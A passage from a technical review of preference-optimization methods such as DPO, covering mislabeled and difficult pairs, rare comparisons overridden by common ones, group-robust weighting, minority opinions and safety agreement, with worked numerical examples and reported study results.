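Researchers disagree about how closely the measures are related. Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between the score gap and validation loss. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into three levels of validation loss and found that the score gaps overlapped heavily across levels. In *Omni-DPO*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) plotted the score gap against the model's own margin and found that pairs with a large gap often have a small margin, and vice versa.

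Omni-DPO uses this mismatch. It multiplies each pair's loss by two factors, one that rises with the gap between the judge's scores and another that falls as the model's margin grows. The most weight goes to pairs where the judge was confident and the model has not yet learned the preference. Peng and colleagues report gains over other methods in general chat and mathematics. A rare but obvious safety comparison would get a large weight under this rule, since the harmful answer should score very low. A subtle one, where the two answers differ only in whether they respond to a hint of distress, would lose weight if the judge missed the difference.

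*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), short for hard preference sampling, uses a fifth meaning of "difficult". For each prompt, the method takes several responses and trains the model to prefer the best one over one of the others, which it picks with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. If two rejected responses are otherwise equally likely and their rewards differ by 2, the better one is picked about seven times as often. Training therefore focuses mostly on distinguishing the best answer from close competitors.

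Zou and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF and found that their method made the reward margin between the best response and the others 89% larger on average than DPO and similar methods did. On PKU-Safety, a dataset about harmful requests that the models had not trained on, the margin was 83% larger. The quality scores were about the same. This suggests that difficult comparisons can be useful for safety, but the loss was designed to widen the margin, and the margin doesn't measure how often a model gives harmful answers. The method also doesn't address rare cases, since it changes which rejected response the model trains on but not how often each kind of prompt appears.

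Data and model size explain part of the remaining conflict. Difficult pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, than in the cleaner Argilla-7k. Model size is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the reward models in the study by Qi and colleagues learned more from difficult pairs than from random ones, even though they had only 2 billion parameters, fewer than any model in Gao and colleagues' size experiment. Scoring an answer may be easier than writing one, so this result doesn't refute a capacity limit, but it shows that the limit depends on the task.

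The results fit together best if difficult pairs are a mixture. Some have wrong labels, some are close to a tie, and some are correct but require a skill the model lacks. Examples from Argilla-7k support this. The pairs printed from around the point where Mistral's performance starts to decline are correctly labeled, and include the long sum and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Pairs that look mislabeled appear at the very top of the difficulty ranking. In one of these, the chosen answer to a multiple-choice question about football tickets sounds like an excited child, and the rejected answer is "Yes." Gao and colleagues show only three pairs at each level, so the proportions are unknown.

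### Which wrong labels can be found

If developers could tell the mislabeled pairs from the rest, they could remove only those and keep the correct difficult ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) shows how far this is possible when each pair has a single label. Suppose the true rewards of two responses differ by d. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest raters still choose the worse response with probability σ(−d), so one surprising label does not prove that anything went wrong. If flipped and correct labels were equally common, even a perfect model of people's preferences would misjudge at least this share of them:

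1 / (1 + e^|d|)

That is 50% at d = 0, 27% at d = 1 and 5% at d = 3. In practice flipped labels are in the minority, which makes an accusation riskier. If one label in ten is flipped, Bayes' rule gives these odds:

| True reward difference | Chance that a label contradicting the true preference was flipped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 94% |

Errors can therefore be detected in principle only when one answer is clearly better. We could be sure of finding every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs only if the true differences between answers were on the order of log n, which is about 11 for UltraFeedback. With a difference that large, only one honest rater in 60,000 would pick the worse answer.

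The method flags a label only when the model's preference clearly contradicts it. In a simulation where only clear-cut comparisons had flipped labels, it flagged 95% of the flipped pairs and under 1% of the correct ones. It did much worse with a real language model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 10–30% had randomly flipped labels. There it flagged 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the others.

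Even so, the reliability-weighted model performed well. With 30% of the labels flipped, it won 55.1% of comparisons against a DPO model trained on the unflipped data, while ordinary DPO's win rate fell to 34.5%. But a rival method, PLC-DPO, won 54.0% in the same test, even though its corrections landed on flipped pairs no more often than chance. A method can evidently raise the win rate without finding the wrong labels, so Selective DPO's higher win rate doesn't prove that the pairs it discarded were bad.

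Random flips are also easier to handle than errors that follow a pattern. The theory requires the first round of training to move the model in roughly the right direction, and patterned errors can prevent this. If raters tended to prefer flattering answers, the model would learn to flatter and would then flag the few pairs in which an honest answer won. Any method that relies on the model's own margins cannot distinguish a correct but rare exception to a common pattern from a mistake.

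### What a difficulty filter could remove unseen

Liu, Gao and Pang and their colleagues all used chat benchmarks and a handful of academic tests, none of which measured safety as a category. Qi and colleagues used RewardBench, which has a safety section that tests whether a reward model prefers refusals where they are appropriate. On all four datasets, training on the hardest tenth of pairs gave a higher safety score than training on the full data, for example 84.5% against 80.1% on Skywork. It also beat training on a random tenth every time, so the choice of pairs clearly mattered. This is the best evidence in any of the four studies that difficult pairs help with safety. However, it covers only the judgements of reward models, not what a chat model writes, and it doesn't separate common kinds of safety request from rare ones.

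The same models got worse at reasoning on all four datasets. On Skywork, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. Training on a random tenth of the data gave 63.4%, so most of that loss came from having less data. On RLHFlow, a random tenth gave 75.6% and the hardest tenth 69.9%, so selecting for difficulty also lowered accuracy there.

Selective DPO is an even clearer example of a better average hiding a loss. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO, although its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had more than doubled. The other three models' scores also fell, by 1 to 6 points. Gao and colleagues say this happened because the filter had removed many mathematics pairs and because the model often reached the right answer but didn't put it in the required format. The size of Mistral's drop is uncertain, since it lost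 only 2 points when Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment.

This kind of filter is especially likely to discard a rare category, because a pair's validation loss depends on what the model learned from other pairs. In the earlier example, a category has 61 pairs, or 0.1% of UltraFeedback, and each of the six models that measure difficulty trains on only about 30 of them. If 30 are too few to learn from and nothing carries over from the common pairs, the held-out ones keep a margin near zero, where the loss is 0.69. Any useful model gives more than half of all held-out pairs a positive margin, so the median loss is below 0.69. All 61 pairs then fall into the discarded half, including any that the final model could have learned from the full set.

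The usual benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, would not reveal the loss, because a category with a 0.1% share would supply about one of its 805 prompts.

Reward-gap selection would keep all 61 pairs if the selector also gave them small gaps, which would raise their share of the data from 0.1% to 1%. But a finished model has usually learned to refuse obviously harmful requests, so it would give those pairs a large gap. The model in training, which may not have learned to refuse them yet, would then never train on those pairs. MixDPO would keep any pair whose answers the judge rated about equally, but only for imitation, so the model would learn to write something like the better answer but not what was wrong with the other.

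Gao and colleagues found a simple way to repair the mathematics score. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, Mistral's GSM8K score went back up to 28.6%, so much of the data that helped with mathematics must have been just beyond the cutoff. They knew about the problem because they had tested the model on mathematics, and a developer who has no test for a rare category has no reason to move the cutoff.

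## When common comparisons override rare ones

Common comparisons can override a rare one even when every label is correct and the data is unlimited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* illustrates this with a three-response example small enough to work through by hand.

The responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is the best. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes response 1 more probable and response 2 less probable. At the start, θ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1.

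The data contains five comparisons of responses 1 and 2, five of responses 2 and 3, and 50 of responses 1 and 3. DPO makes the model worse on this data, but it works well if each comparison occurs ten times:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| DPO, counts 5, 5 and 50 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
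| DPO, counts 10, 10 and 10 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either set of counts | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The 50 common comparisons are right, since response 1 is better than response 3. But this model can favor response 1 over response 3 only by raising θ, which also makes the best response less probable.

Setting β = 1 reproduces the DPO results. The margin is then θ when response 1 beats response 3, −θ when 2 beats 3, and −2θ when 2 beats 1. Each kind of comparison pulls on θ in proportion to its count times the gap between how often judges prefer the better response and how often the model predicts they will. The pull from comparing responses 1 and 2 counts double because that margin changes twice as fast with θ. At the start, the model predicts 50% for every comparison, while judges prefer response 1 to response 3 about 73% of the time, so the common comparisons pull θ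 up with a strength of 50 × 0.23, or about 11.6. The rare ones pull it down with a combined strength of 4.2. The pulls balance at θ = 0.40.

DPO's implicit weights shift towards the rare comparisons, but not by enough to outweigh the common ones. At θ = 0.40, a pair in which response 2 beats response 1 has a weight of 0.69, compared with 0.40 for a pair in which response 1 beats response 3. IPO's squared loss doesn't help much either. It moves θ less far but still in the wrong direction, and the average reward falls to 0.969.

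Multiplying the loss of the ten rare comparisons by 3 would work here, because it raises their initial pull to 12.6, just enough to move θ the right way. But a developer would have to know which comparisons needed the extra weight.

### Why the counts matter, and when they stop

The theorem behind the example describes what DPO does with unlimited data. Among all the rewards that the model can express, DPO finds those that minimize

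Σ n(a, b) × KL(true preference probability, model's preference probability)

The sum runs over all pairs of responses a and b, and n(a, b) is the number of times the data compares them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero only when they are equal. The result follows because the average logistic loss on a pair equals its KL term plus a constant that depends only on how divided the judges are, so minimizing the loss also minimizes the KL term. Geometrically, DPO projects the true rewards onto the set of rewards the model can express, giving more weight to errors on pairs that are compared more often.

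If the model can express the true rewards exactly, every KL term can be zero at once. The number of times each comparison appears then doesn't affect the optimum, as long as each appears at least once. The effect of importance weights on image classifiers fades for the same reason.

Real training falls short of this optimum in two ways. A single pass through the data stops long before every term reaches zero, so common comparisons still dominate most of the updates. Preferences estimated from only a few judgements are also noisy. If judges prefer response 2 to response 1 73% of the time, there is a 12% chance that most of five judgements will favor response 1, and a model that fitted those five perfectly would learn the wrong preference.

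Large language models may not be too simple in the theorem's sense, although the paper suggests they are. It argues that a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it usually cannot represent the true rewards. That is correct for all possible text, but the common version of UltraFeedback contains only about 122,000 responses, and an 8-billion-parameter model can match almost any set of rewards on so few. The limit is more likely to apply when developers train only a small add-on to the model, or when the model has to apply what it learned to new prompts.

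### AuxDPO: extra freedom instead of extra weight

AuxDPO leaves the counts unchanged and gives the model more ways to fit the comparisons. It adds an adjustable offset to the reward of every training response, so the margin becomes the usual DPO margin plus the chosen response's offset minus the rejected one's. Without a restriction, the offsets could fit all the preferences without the model learning anything. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the result if a developer used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, at least for small changes to the model.

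In the example, this condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset, while response 3 can have any offset. The comparison between responses 1 and 2 then depends only on θ, and their true reward difference of 1 requires θ = −0.5. Giving responses 1 and 2 an offset of 1.5 each, and response 3 none, makes the other two comparisons fit exactly too. The 50 common comparisons no longer affect θ because the offsets account for what the model could not express.

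This works less neatly in a large model because, with billions of parameters and only a few responses in each batch, usually only offsets of zero meet the condition exactly. The full-scale version therefore replaces the condition with a penalty and adds a term that keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. Each training pair also has its own offsets, which could absorb a rare preference that the model ought to learn.

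AuxDPO still did well on MMLU-Pro, a general test made up of difficult multiple-choice questions. The paper reports that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 25.4% before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. None of the language-model experiments varied how often each kind of comparison occurred, so the evidence that AuxDPO protects rare comparisons comes only from the three-response example.

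### When people want opposite answers

In the three-response example, all the comparisons come from one consistent set of rewards. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder case, in which people disagree about the same question and no single ranking can satisfy them all.

The researchers started from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on world affairs with the answers people gave in different countries. GPT-3.5 rewrote each question in several conversational styles and wrote a response for each possible answer. For each preference pair, the researchers drew the chosen response in proportion to how many people in a country held that opinion, and picked the rejected response at random from those expressing other opinions. They built separate datasets for the United States (469 survey questions), Pakistan (219) and South Africa (162).

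Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia 2.8B. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to state an opinion and then write a response that expressed it. They then ran DPO with β = 0.1 for 20 passes through the data. During DPO, the margin rose on test pairs whose chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling on pairs whose chosen response expressed the least common one.

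This result follows from the DPO loss, as one of the survey questions shows. Asked about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of people answered "somewhat good job" and 8% "very bad job". Comparisons between these two answers therefore favor the majority view seven times as often as the minority view. If m is the margin in favor of the majority view, the average update is proportional to 7/8 − σ(m) and reaches zero at m = log 7, or about 1.95. The minority pairs then have a margin of −1.95 and a weight of 0.875, seven times that of the majority pairs, which exactly offsets their smaller number. But the weights reach this balance only after the model has moved well away from the minority view.

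At β = 0.1, this modest margin multiplies the odds of the majority's preferred response over the minority's by about 290 million. A model trained fully to this optimum would almost never express the minority view.

The trained models did drift away from the survey results. Yao and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the opinions each model expressed and those in the survey, where zero is a perfect match:

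| Country | GPT-2 Large: fine-tuning only | DPO | GDPO | Pythia 2.8B: fine-tuning only | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

In all six cases, DPO left the model further from the survey than supervised fine-tuning alone had.

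Reweighting, including group DRO, can only change the compromise between the two sides. If a developer multiplied the loss of the "very bad job" pairs by seven, the two opinions would have equal weight and the ideal margin would be zero. DPO would then leave the odds between the two opinions as they were after supervised fine-tuning.

The proposed remedy, group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), removes the contradiction instead. The model still states an opinion before it writes a response, but GDPO trains the two steps separately. One part of the loss trains the model to state each opinion as often as people in the survey held it. The other part applies DPO to the responses, with the chosen opinion added to the prompt. The model can then learn to prefer one response when the speaker thinks the EU did a very bad job and the other when the speaker thinks the opposite, without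 contradiction. Under GDPO, the margins of both majority and minority pairs rose.

GDPO also came closest to the survey in every case, partly because its loss directly rewards a match. When Yao and colleagues trained with each part of the loss separately, only the part that matches opinion frequencies narrowed the distance substantially. Models trained with GDPO also more often wrote responses that expressed the opinion they had just stated, which is better evidence that the preference part helps. For the US data, GPT-2 Large did this in 63% of its responses under GDPO and 44% under DPO. GDPO also matched the ratings better than DPO in a test with real Amazon film reviews, where the rating served as the opinion.

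The method needs data in which the opinion behind each response is known, and a separate model for each group of people. Matching how often raters preferred each answer may also be the wrong goal for safety. If 8% of raters preferred a dangerous answer, a model should not give that answer 8% of the time. Yao and colleagues suggest that developers could choose the target frequencies for such topics themselves instead of letting them depend on who rated the data.

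### When everyone agrees about safety

People with different goals may still agree about what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, asked whether a reward model can learn this agreement from such people's pooled comparisons. They assumed that each user's reward has a personal part and a shared part. The shared part subtracts a penalty K for every unsafe step in a sequence of actions.

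Their first theorem gives a size of penalty that guarantees agreement:

K > 2 × L × R

Here L is the number of steps in a sequence and R is the largest personal reward or loss possible in one step. Personal rewards can make two sequences differ by at most 2LR, so if the penalty for an unsafe step is larger than that, a single unsafe step outweighs all personal rewards. Every user then prefers any safe sequence to any unsafe one, and the learned reward also ranks safe sequences higher.

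With unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards it can express, the Bradley–Terry model is known to rank options by their Borda count, the average chance that a random user prefers the option to a random alternative. If everyone prefers A to B, then A beats any third option at least as often as B does, so A's count is higher whether one group supplies half the data or 99% of it.

On questions where users disagree, a large enough majority decides everything. The second theorem gives a share of the data above which the learned ranking is exactly the majority's:

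(T − 1) / (N + T)

T is the number of sequences under comparison. For each disputed pair, Lin and Brown count how many other sequences lie between the two in the majority's ranking, and N is the smallest count. If the sequences in any disputed pair are adjacent in that ranking, N is 0 and the threshold is 99% for 100 sequences. If the sequences in every disputed pair lie at opposite ends, the threshold is 50%. A majority that meets the threshold is guaranteed to be enough, but a smaller one may be too.

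Lin and Brown tested the theorems in simulated control tasks where one kind of user supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. In one task, the majority wanted a ball to stand still and the minority wanted it to move fast, but both wanted it to stay between two walls. The learned reward favored safe sequences over unsafe ones, but it overrated what the majority wanted. The penalty was only 10. With the ball task's 64 steps and personal rewards of up to 1 per step, the theorem's guarantee requires a penalty above 128, so agreement can apparently persist at penalties well below that level.

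But a correct ranking didn't ensure safe behavior. With balanced data, an agent trained on a mixture of the learned reward and a new task reward committed safety violations 35% as often, on average, as an unconstrained agent. With imbalanced data, that figure rose to 45%. Most of the increase came from the ball task, where results varied widely between runs. The researchers' own method first learns a range of behaviors from the users' preferences, then combines them to do the new task. It kept violations at 2–4% with either kind of data.

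This is weaker evidence about rare safety comparisons than the tenfold imbalance suggests, because the imbalance was between the users' goals, and safety comparisons were plentiful. In a small language test, 80% of the data came from one simulated user and 20% from another, but about half the pairs set a harmful response against a safe one. The theorems also assume unlimited data, which removes the problem of rarity. All the labels came from formulas, and when Lin and Brown flipped some of them at random, safety got worse while task performance hardly changed.

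### How a unanimous preference can still lose

The Borda argument also depends on a reward model that can express any ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features of a response, which cannot express every ranking. It proves that such a model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or many similar losses, can rank B above A even when every judge prefers A.

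Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example that needs only one judge. The following numbers fit their construction. Three responses have two features each: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The judge gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so a scores 0.5, c scores 0.05 and b scores 0. The judge prefers a to c and c to b.

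Now suppose that the reward model must also weight the two features, but its weight vector must have length 1, so training can change only the vector's direction. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature, and getting these right by a wide margin reduces the loss most. The best vector therefore points only about 3 degrees away from the first feature's axis. It would have to turn by more than 45 degrees to rank c above b, so the model ranks b above c, even though nobody disputes that c is better.

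The loss gives the neglected comparison, b against c, about twice the weight of the other two. But b and c are so similar that its gradient is only a seventh as long as that of a against b. Subtle safety comparisons could be neglected for the same reason.

Common and clear-cut comparisons use up most of the fixed length, leaving little for rare ones. Disagreement between judges has the same effect even if developers don't fix the length. When some judges prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, any large difference in reward between the two increases the loss, so minimizing the loss keeps rewards small.

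Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width, with suitable limits on their parameters. They choose the data after fixing the size of the model, so these are worst cases and don't show that a large reward model would fail on ordinary data.

Changing the data offers a better guarantee. For weighted sums of features, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under certain assumptions, unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all directions equally and the distance between the two responses is the same in every pair. Real datasets are far from meeting these conditions, but the result supports collecting or reweighting comparisons so that no direction dominates.

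### Contradiction, competition or a shared direction

These cases suggest checking whether a rare comparison contradicts the common ones, competes with them for limited capacity, or shares their direction.

Cases where common and rare pairs push the model in the same direction are the easiest to detect. If training on the common pairs alone raises the margin of the rare ones, the model is already learning the rare preference from the common pairs, and giving the rare pairs extra weight matters less. A positive inner product between the gradients of the common and rare pairs gives an earlier indication.

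A negative inner product is harder to interpret, because it can occur even when a model could satisfy both comparisons. Suppose the model in the three-response example had a separate adjustable number for each response. The gradients for "1 beats 3" and "2 beats 1" would still partly oppose each other, because one raises response 1 and the other lowers it, but the model could satisfy both by ranking response 2 first, response 1 second and response 3 last. A more informative test is to train a larger part of the model, or train for longer, and then check new examples of the rare kind. If their margin recovers, the comparisons were competing for capacity, and reweighting or AuxDPO might help. If it stays negative while the common margins keep rising, the comparisons more likely contradict each other, and someone has to decide which preference takes priority or give the model a way to distinguish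 the cases.

Whether common comparisons override rare ones also depends on whether the model can distinguish their prompts. In the earlier example, a question about medicine doses contains a faint hint of self-harm. The usual preference for a plain, direct answer doesn't contradict the preference for one that picks up the hint, because the prompts differ. But a model that can't detect the hint can't distinguish them. If one such question in 1,000 contains a hint, the DPO loss then favors the plain answer by a margin of log 999, or about 6.9, on all of them. Multiplying the rare pair's loss by 999 would reduce that margin to zero, but it would also remove the preference for a plain answer on the 999 ordinary questions. More varied examples of the hint would be more useful, because the model could learn to detect it.

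## Three attempts to give rare groups and severe harms more weight

A developer needs a rule for finding neglected comparisons before giving them extra weight. The rule can select groups with a high loss, labels with few examples, or especially bad outcomes. Researchers have tried all three with language models, but only the work on labels with few examples tests rarity on real text. The other two mainly test differences between groups of people and the severity of harm, neither of which has to be rare.

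### Following the group with the highest loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts group DRO to preference pairs, so training minimizes the average DPO loss of whichever group currently has the highest average. The method's acronym, GRPO, usually refers to group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method.

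Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight α for each group, with all the weights adding up to 1, and shifts them gradually. Take the earlier example of 980 common pairs and 20 rare ones. Suppose both groups start with α = 0.5, the common pairs have a margin of 0.5 and the rare pairs are still at 0. If the algorithm draws a rare pair, one update with a step size of 0.01 for the weights goes as follows:

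1. The pair's loss is 0.69. The algorithm multiplies it by 1,000/20 to make up for the small size of the group, which gives 34.7.
2. It multiplies the rare group's α by e^(0.01 × 34.7), or 1.41, which raises it from 0.5 to 0.71.
3. It rescales both weights so that they add up to 1 again. The rare group now has 0.59 and the common group 0.41.
4. It updates the model with the pair's gradient multiplied by 0.59 × 1,000/20, or about 29. DPO's implicit weight of 0.5 still applies on top of this.

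If the next pair is a common one, the common group's α barely changes and the pair's gradient is multiplied by only 0.42. But common pairs come up 49 times as often, so group size cancels out over many draws and the weights depend only on each group's average loss. If the margins stayed fixed for 1,000 draws, the rare group's α would reach about 0.90. Even with α still at 0.5, the rare pairs have a gradient share of 57%, compared with 2.6% under plain DPO.

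This correction makes training depend heavily on a few large steps. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the method converges when the loss is convex, as it is when developers train only a model's last layer. Their bound on the number of updates needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the size of the dataset divided by the size of the smallest group. If 20 of 1,000 pairs are rare, the bound is 25 times as high as it would be with two equal groups.

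### Size and difficulty tested separately

Ramesh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about rarity, in a small simulation with two groups and 300 preference pairs. They compared their method with ordinary DPO and with a simpler correction that weights each pair by the inverse of its group's size.

When the groups differed only in size, with a split of 20% to 80%, the simple correction did almost as well as the robust method. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, the simple correction had no effect, while the robust method lowered the worse-off group's loss. The robust method had its largest advantage when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. So if rarity is the only problem, a developer can count the pairs in each group and apply the simple correction, without an adaptive method.

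In some versions of the simulation, however, the robust method's variant with IPO's squared loss overfitted and chose worse answers for the worst-performing group than ordinary IPO did.

In a test with a language model, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on survey data from GlobalOpinionQA to predict the most common answer in each of five countries. The data had 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. Each prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each one without contradiction.

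With the squared loss, the robust method improved both the loss and the accuracy of the worst-off group over five runs, and it narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. It raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, which already had the lowest accuracy before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan has the most data. Even the smallest group, China, has 12% of the data, so the experiment tests differences in opinion and difficulty, not rarity.

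Ramesh and colleagues judged both methods mainly by the worst-off group, which is a poor measure of how the average group fares. They warn that their objective can lower average performance, and offer a compromise that mixes it with an ordinary weighted average. A constant χ between 0 and 1 sets the worst-case objective's share of the mix. If the ordinary weights match the group sizes and χ is 0.2, the 20 rare pairs can get at most 0.8 × 2% + 20%, or about 22%, of the group weight. The paper doesn't specify how to choose χ.

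### What a high loss can hide

The method works only if someone has already put each pair in the right group. In the earlier example of a medicine question with a faint hint of self-harm, the pair would probably be labelled "medical questions". If the other 999 pairs in that group have a loss of 0.3 and this one has a loss of 3, it raises the group's average only from 0.3 to 0.303, and the algorithm hardly changes the group's weight. To label such pairs separately, a developer would have to find the hints in advance, which is much of the problem.

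A group can also have a high loss because its labels are wrong. Suppose one group has a clear right answer for every prompt, but 30% of its labels are flipped at random. Even the best possible predictor of these labels has an average loss of 0.61 on new pairs. A group with correct labels and a margin of 0.5 has a loss of 0.47. After 1,000 draws with the step size used above, the noisy group would have about 80% of the weight, although the model has nothing more to learn from it.

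Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) criticize robust methods more broadly in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Some of these methods guard against any shift in the data, including shifts in the prompts and responses themselves. Training may then focus on prompts or responses that almost never occur, leaving the model too cautious to improve on ordinary ones. This criticism applies less to Group Robust Preference Optimization, which can only move weight between groups that a developer has named. The criticism also assumes that very unlikely prompts don't matter in practice, which is false for a rare emergency.

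The alternative that Kim and colleagues propose, DPO-PRO, trusts the prompts and responses and guards only against errors in the preferences. It needs an estimate q of how likely a judge is to prefer one response, for example from asking ten judges. Training then uses the least favourable probability within

q ± √(ρ q(1 − q))

where ρ sets the amount of caution. "Least favourable" means whichever end of the range gives the current model the higher loss. The table shows the effect at ρ = 0.1, the most cautious setting in the study.

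| Judges who prefer response A | Best margin under DPO | Best margin under DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

At this setting, the model learns nothing from pairs on which the judges split more evenly than about 65 to 35. If only six judges in ten noticed a hint of self-harm, the model would not learn to prefer the answer that responds to it. With a single label per pair, q is 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO, so it doesn't change the weight of rare pairs.

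Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by training the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, with clean preferences and with preferences mixed with their opposites. At ρ = 0.1, this caution lowered performance on clean preferences. A reward model gave DPO-PRO a win rate of 27.2%, against 29.8% for DPO. At the highest noise level, DPO-PRO's win rate was higher, at 24.1% against 21.8%. But that noise level reverses 60% of the preferences, so every q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the best DPO-PRO solution at ρ = 0.1 is to leave the model unchanged. Its advantage there comes from not learning wrong preferences. With a milder setting, ρ = 0.008, DPO-PRO beat DPO on clean data according to the reward model but did slightly worse according to GPT-4o mini.

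In a second task, Llama 3 8B wrote scoring rules to decide which mothers in a health program should get phone calls. With clean preferences, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% noise, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Noisier data seems unlikely to improve a method by almost 29 points, so these scores probably vary a lot from run to run.

### Rare labels in messages from patients

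Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) dealt with rarity directly in PVminerLLM2, a set of models that label what patients and healthcare staff express in messages. If a patient asks whether to phone the clinic or wait for a call about a referral, the model should mark the parts of the message that concern partnership, shared decisions and coordination of care. The data has 1,137 messages, with 8 main categories and 33 subcategories.

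The chosen response in each preference pair is the correct annotation. The rejected one is a copy with a single error, which can be a missing label, an extra label, or a label swapped for one the model often confuses with it. Mislabeled pairs are much less of a danger here than in chat data, because experts agreed on a codebook and nobody had to judge which of two responses was better.

Each pair gets a weight based on the rarest main category in its message. The rarest category has 108 examples and the most common has 671, so plain inverse frequency would give messages with the rarest category up to 6.2 times the weight of messages with only the most common. Fodeh and colleagues smooth these weights with the effective-number formula from image classification, which lowers the ratio to 4.8 when the formula's parameter b is 0.999 and to 1.5 when b is 0.99.

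They tested this weighting separately on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds.

| Training | Main categories | Subcategories | Marked text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.0 | 72.0 | 84.8 | 77.9 |
| Followed by DPO | 70.2 | 64.4 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
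| DPO with rarity weights | 72.4 | 67.5 | 84.1 | 74.7 |
| DPO with extra weight on label tokens | 75.0 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 75.4 |
| DPO with a confidence term | 77.9 | 74.4 | 84.1 | 78.8 |
| DPO with all three changes | 81.4 | 75.5 | 85.5 | 80.8 |

Rarity weights recovered 2 of the roughly 5 points that DPO had lost, but left the model worse than it was before preference training. The confidence term helped three times as much. It raises the probability of any token the model is unsure about in the correct annotation, which counteracts likelihood displacement. The main problem was evidently that DPO made correct annotations less probable, which rarity weights don't fix.

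The weighting also boosts some common labels, because a message often has several labels and a common one gets the same boost as a rare one in the same message. Fodeh and colleagues give this as the reason for the modest gain. The scores in the table count every occurrence of a label equally, so they mostly reflect common categories.

The study does give results for separate categories, but only for the full method with all three changes:

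| Category | Examples | Supervised fine-tuning | PVminerLLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared decisions, provider | 108 | 42.4 | 45.8 |
| Care coordination, provider | 162 | 77.5 | 72.7 |
| Shared decisions, patient | 163 | 31.1 | 59.0 |
| Partnership, patient | 671 | 85.7 | 88.4 |
| Access to education (subcategory) | 13 | 66.7 | 85.7 |
| Building trust (subcategory) | 37 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Sign-off (subcategory) | 406 | 92.7 | 91.0 |

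Rarer categories didn't consistently gain more. The rarest main category gained 3 points, while of two others with almost the same number of examples, one gained 28 points and the other lost 5. The score for building trust fell while the score for connection, a closely related subcategory, rose. Fodeh and colleagues suspect that training on easily confused labels can overcorrect.

The rarity weights probably had little to do with the higher score for access to education. They depend only on the main categories, and this subcategory belongs to the social determinants of health, which has 536 examples, so a message about access to education got a low weight unless it also contained a rarer main category. The improvement may also be due to chance. There are so few examples of access to education that finding three labels with one error, instead of two labels with two errors, is enough to raise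 the score from 66.7 to 85.7.

Each correct annotation appears in three pairs, and training makes three passes, so the model sees it nine times, not counting the supervised stage. But thirteen messages about education still contain only thirteen ways of mentioning it.

### Optimizing for the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures the bad outcomes that an ordinary average can hide, by averaging only the worst part of the results. Suppose two models have the following win rates on eight prompts:

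| | Win rates on eight prompts (%) | Average | CVaR, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95, 95, 90, 90, 85, 85, 40, 20 | 75 | 30 |
| Model B | 80, 80, 80, 75, 75, 75, 70, 65 | 75 | 67.5 |

The worst quarter of eight prompts is two prompts, so model A's CVaR is the average of 40 and 20. The two models look equally good on average, but model B is much more dependable.

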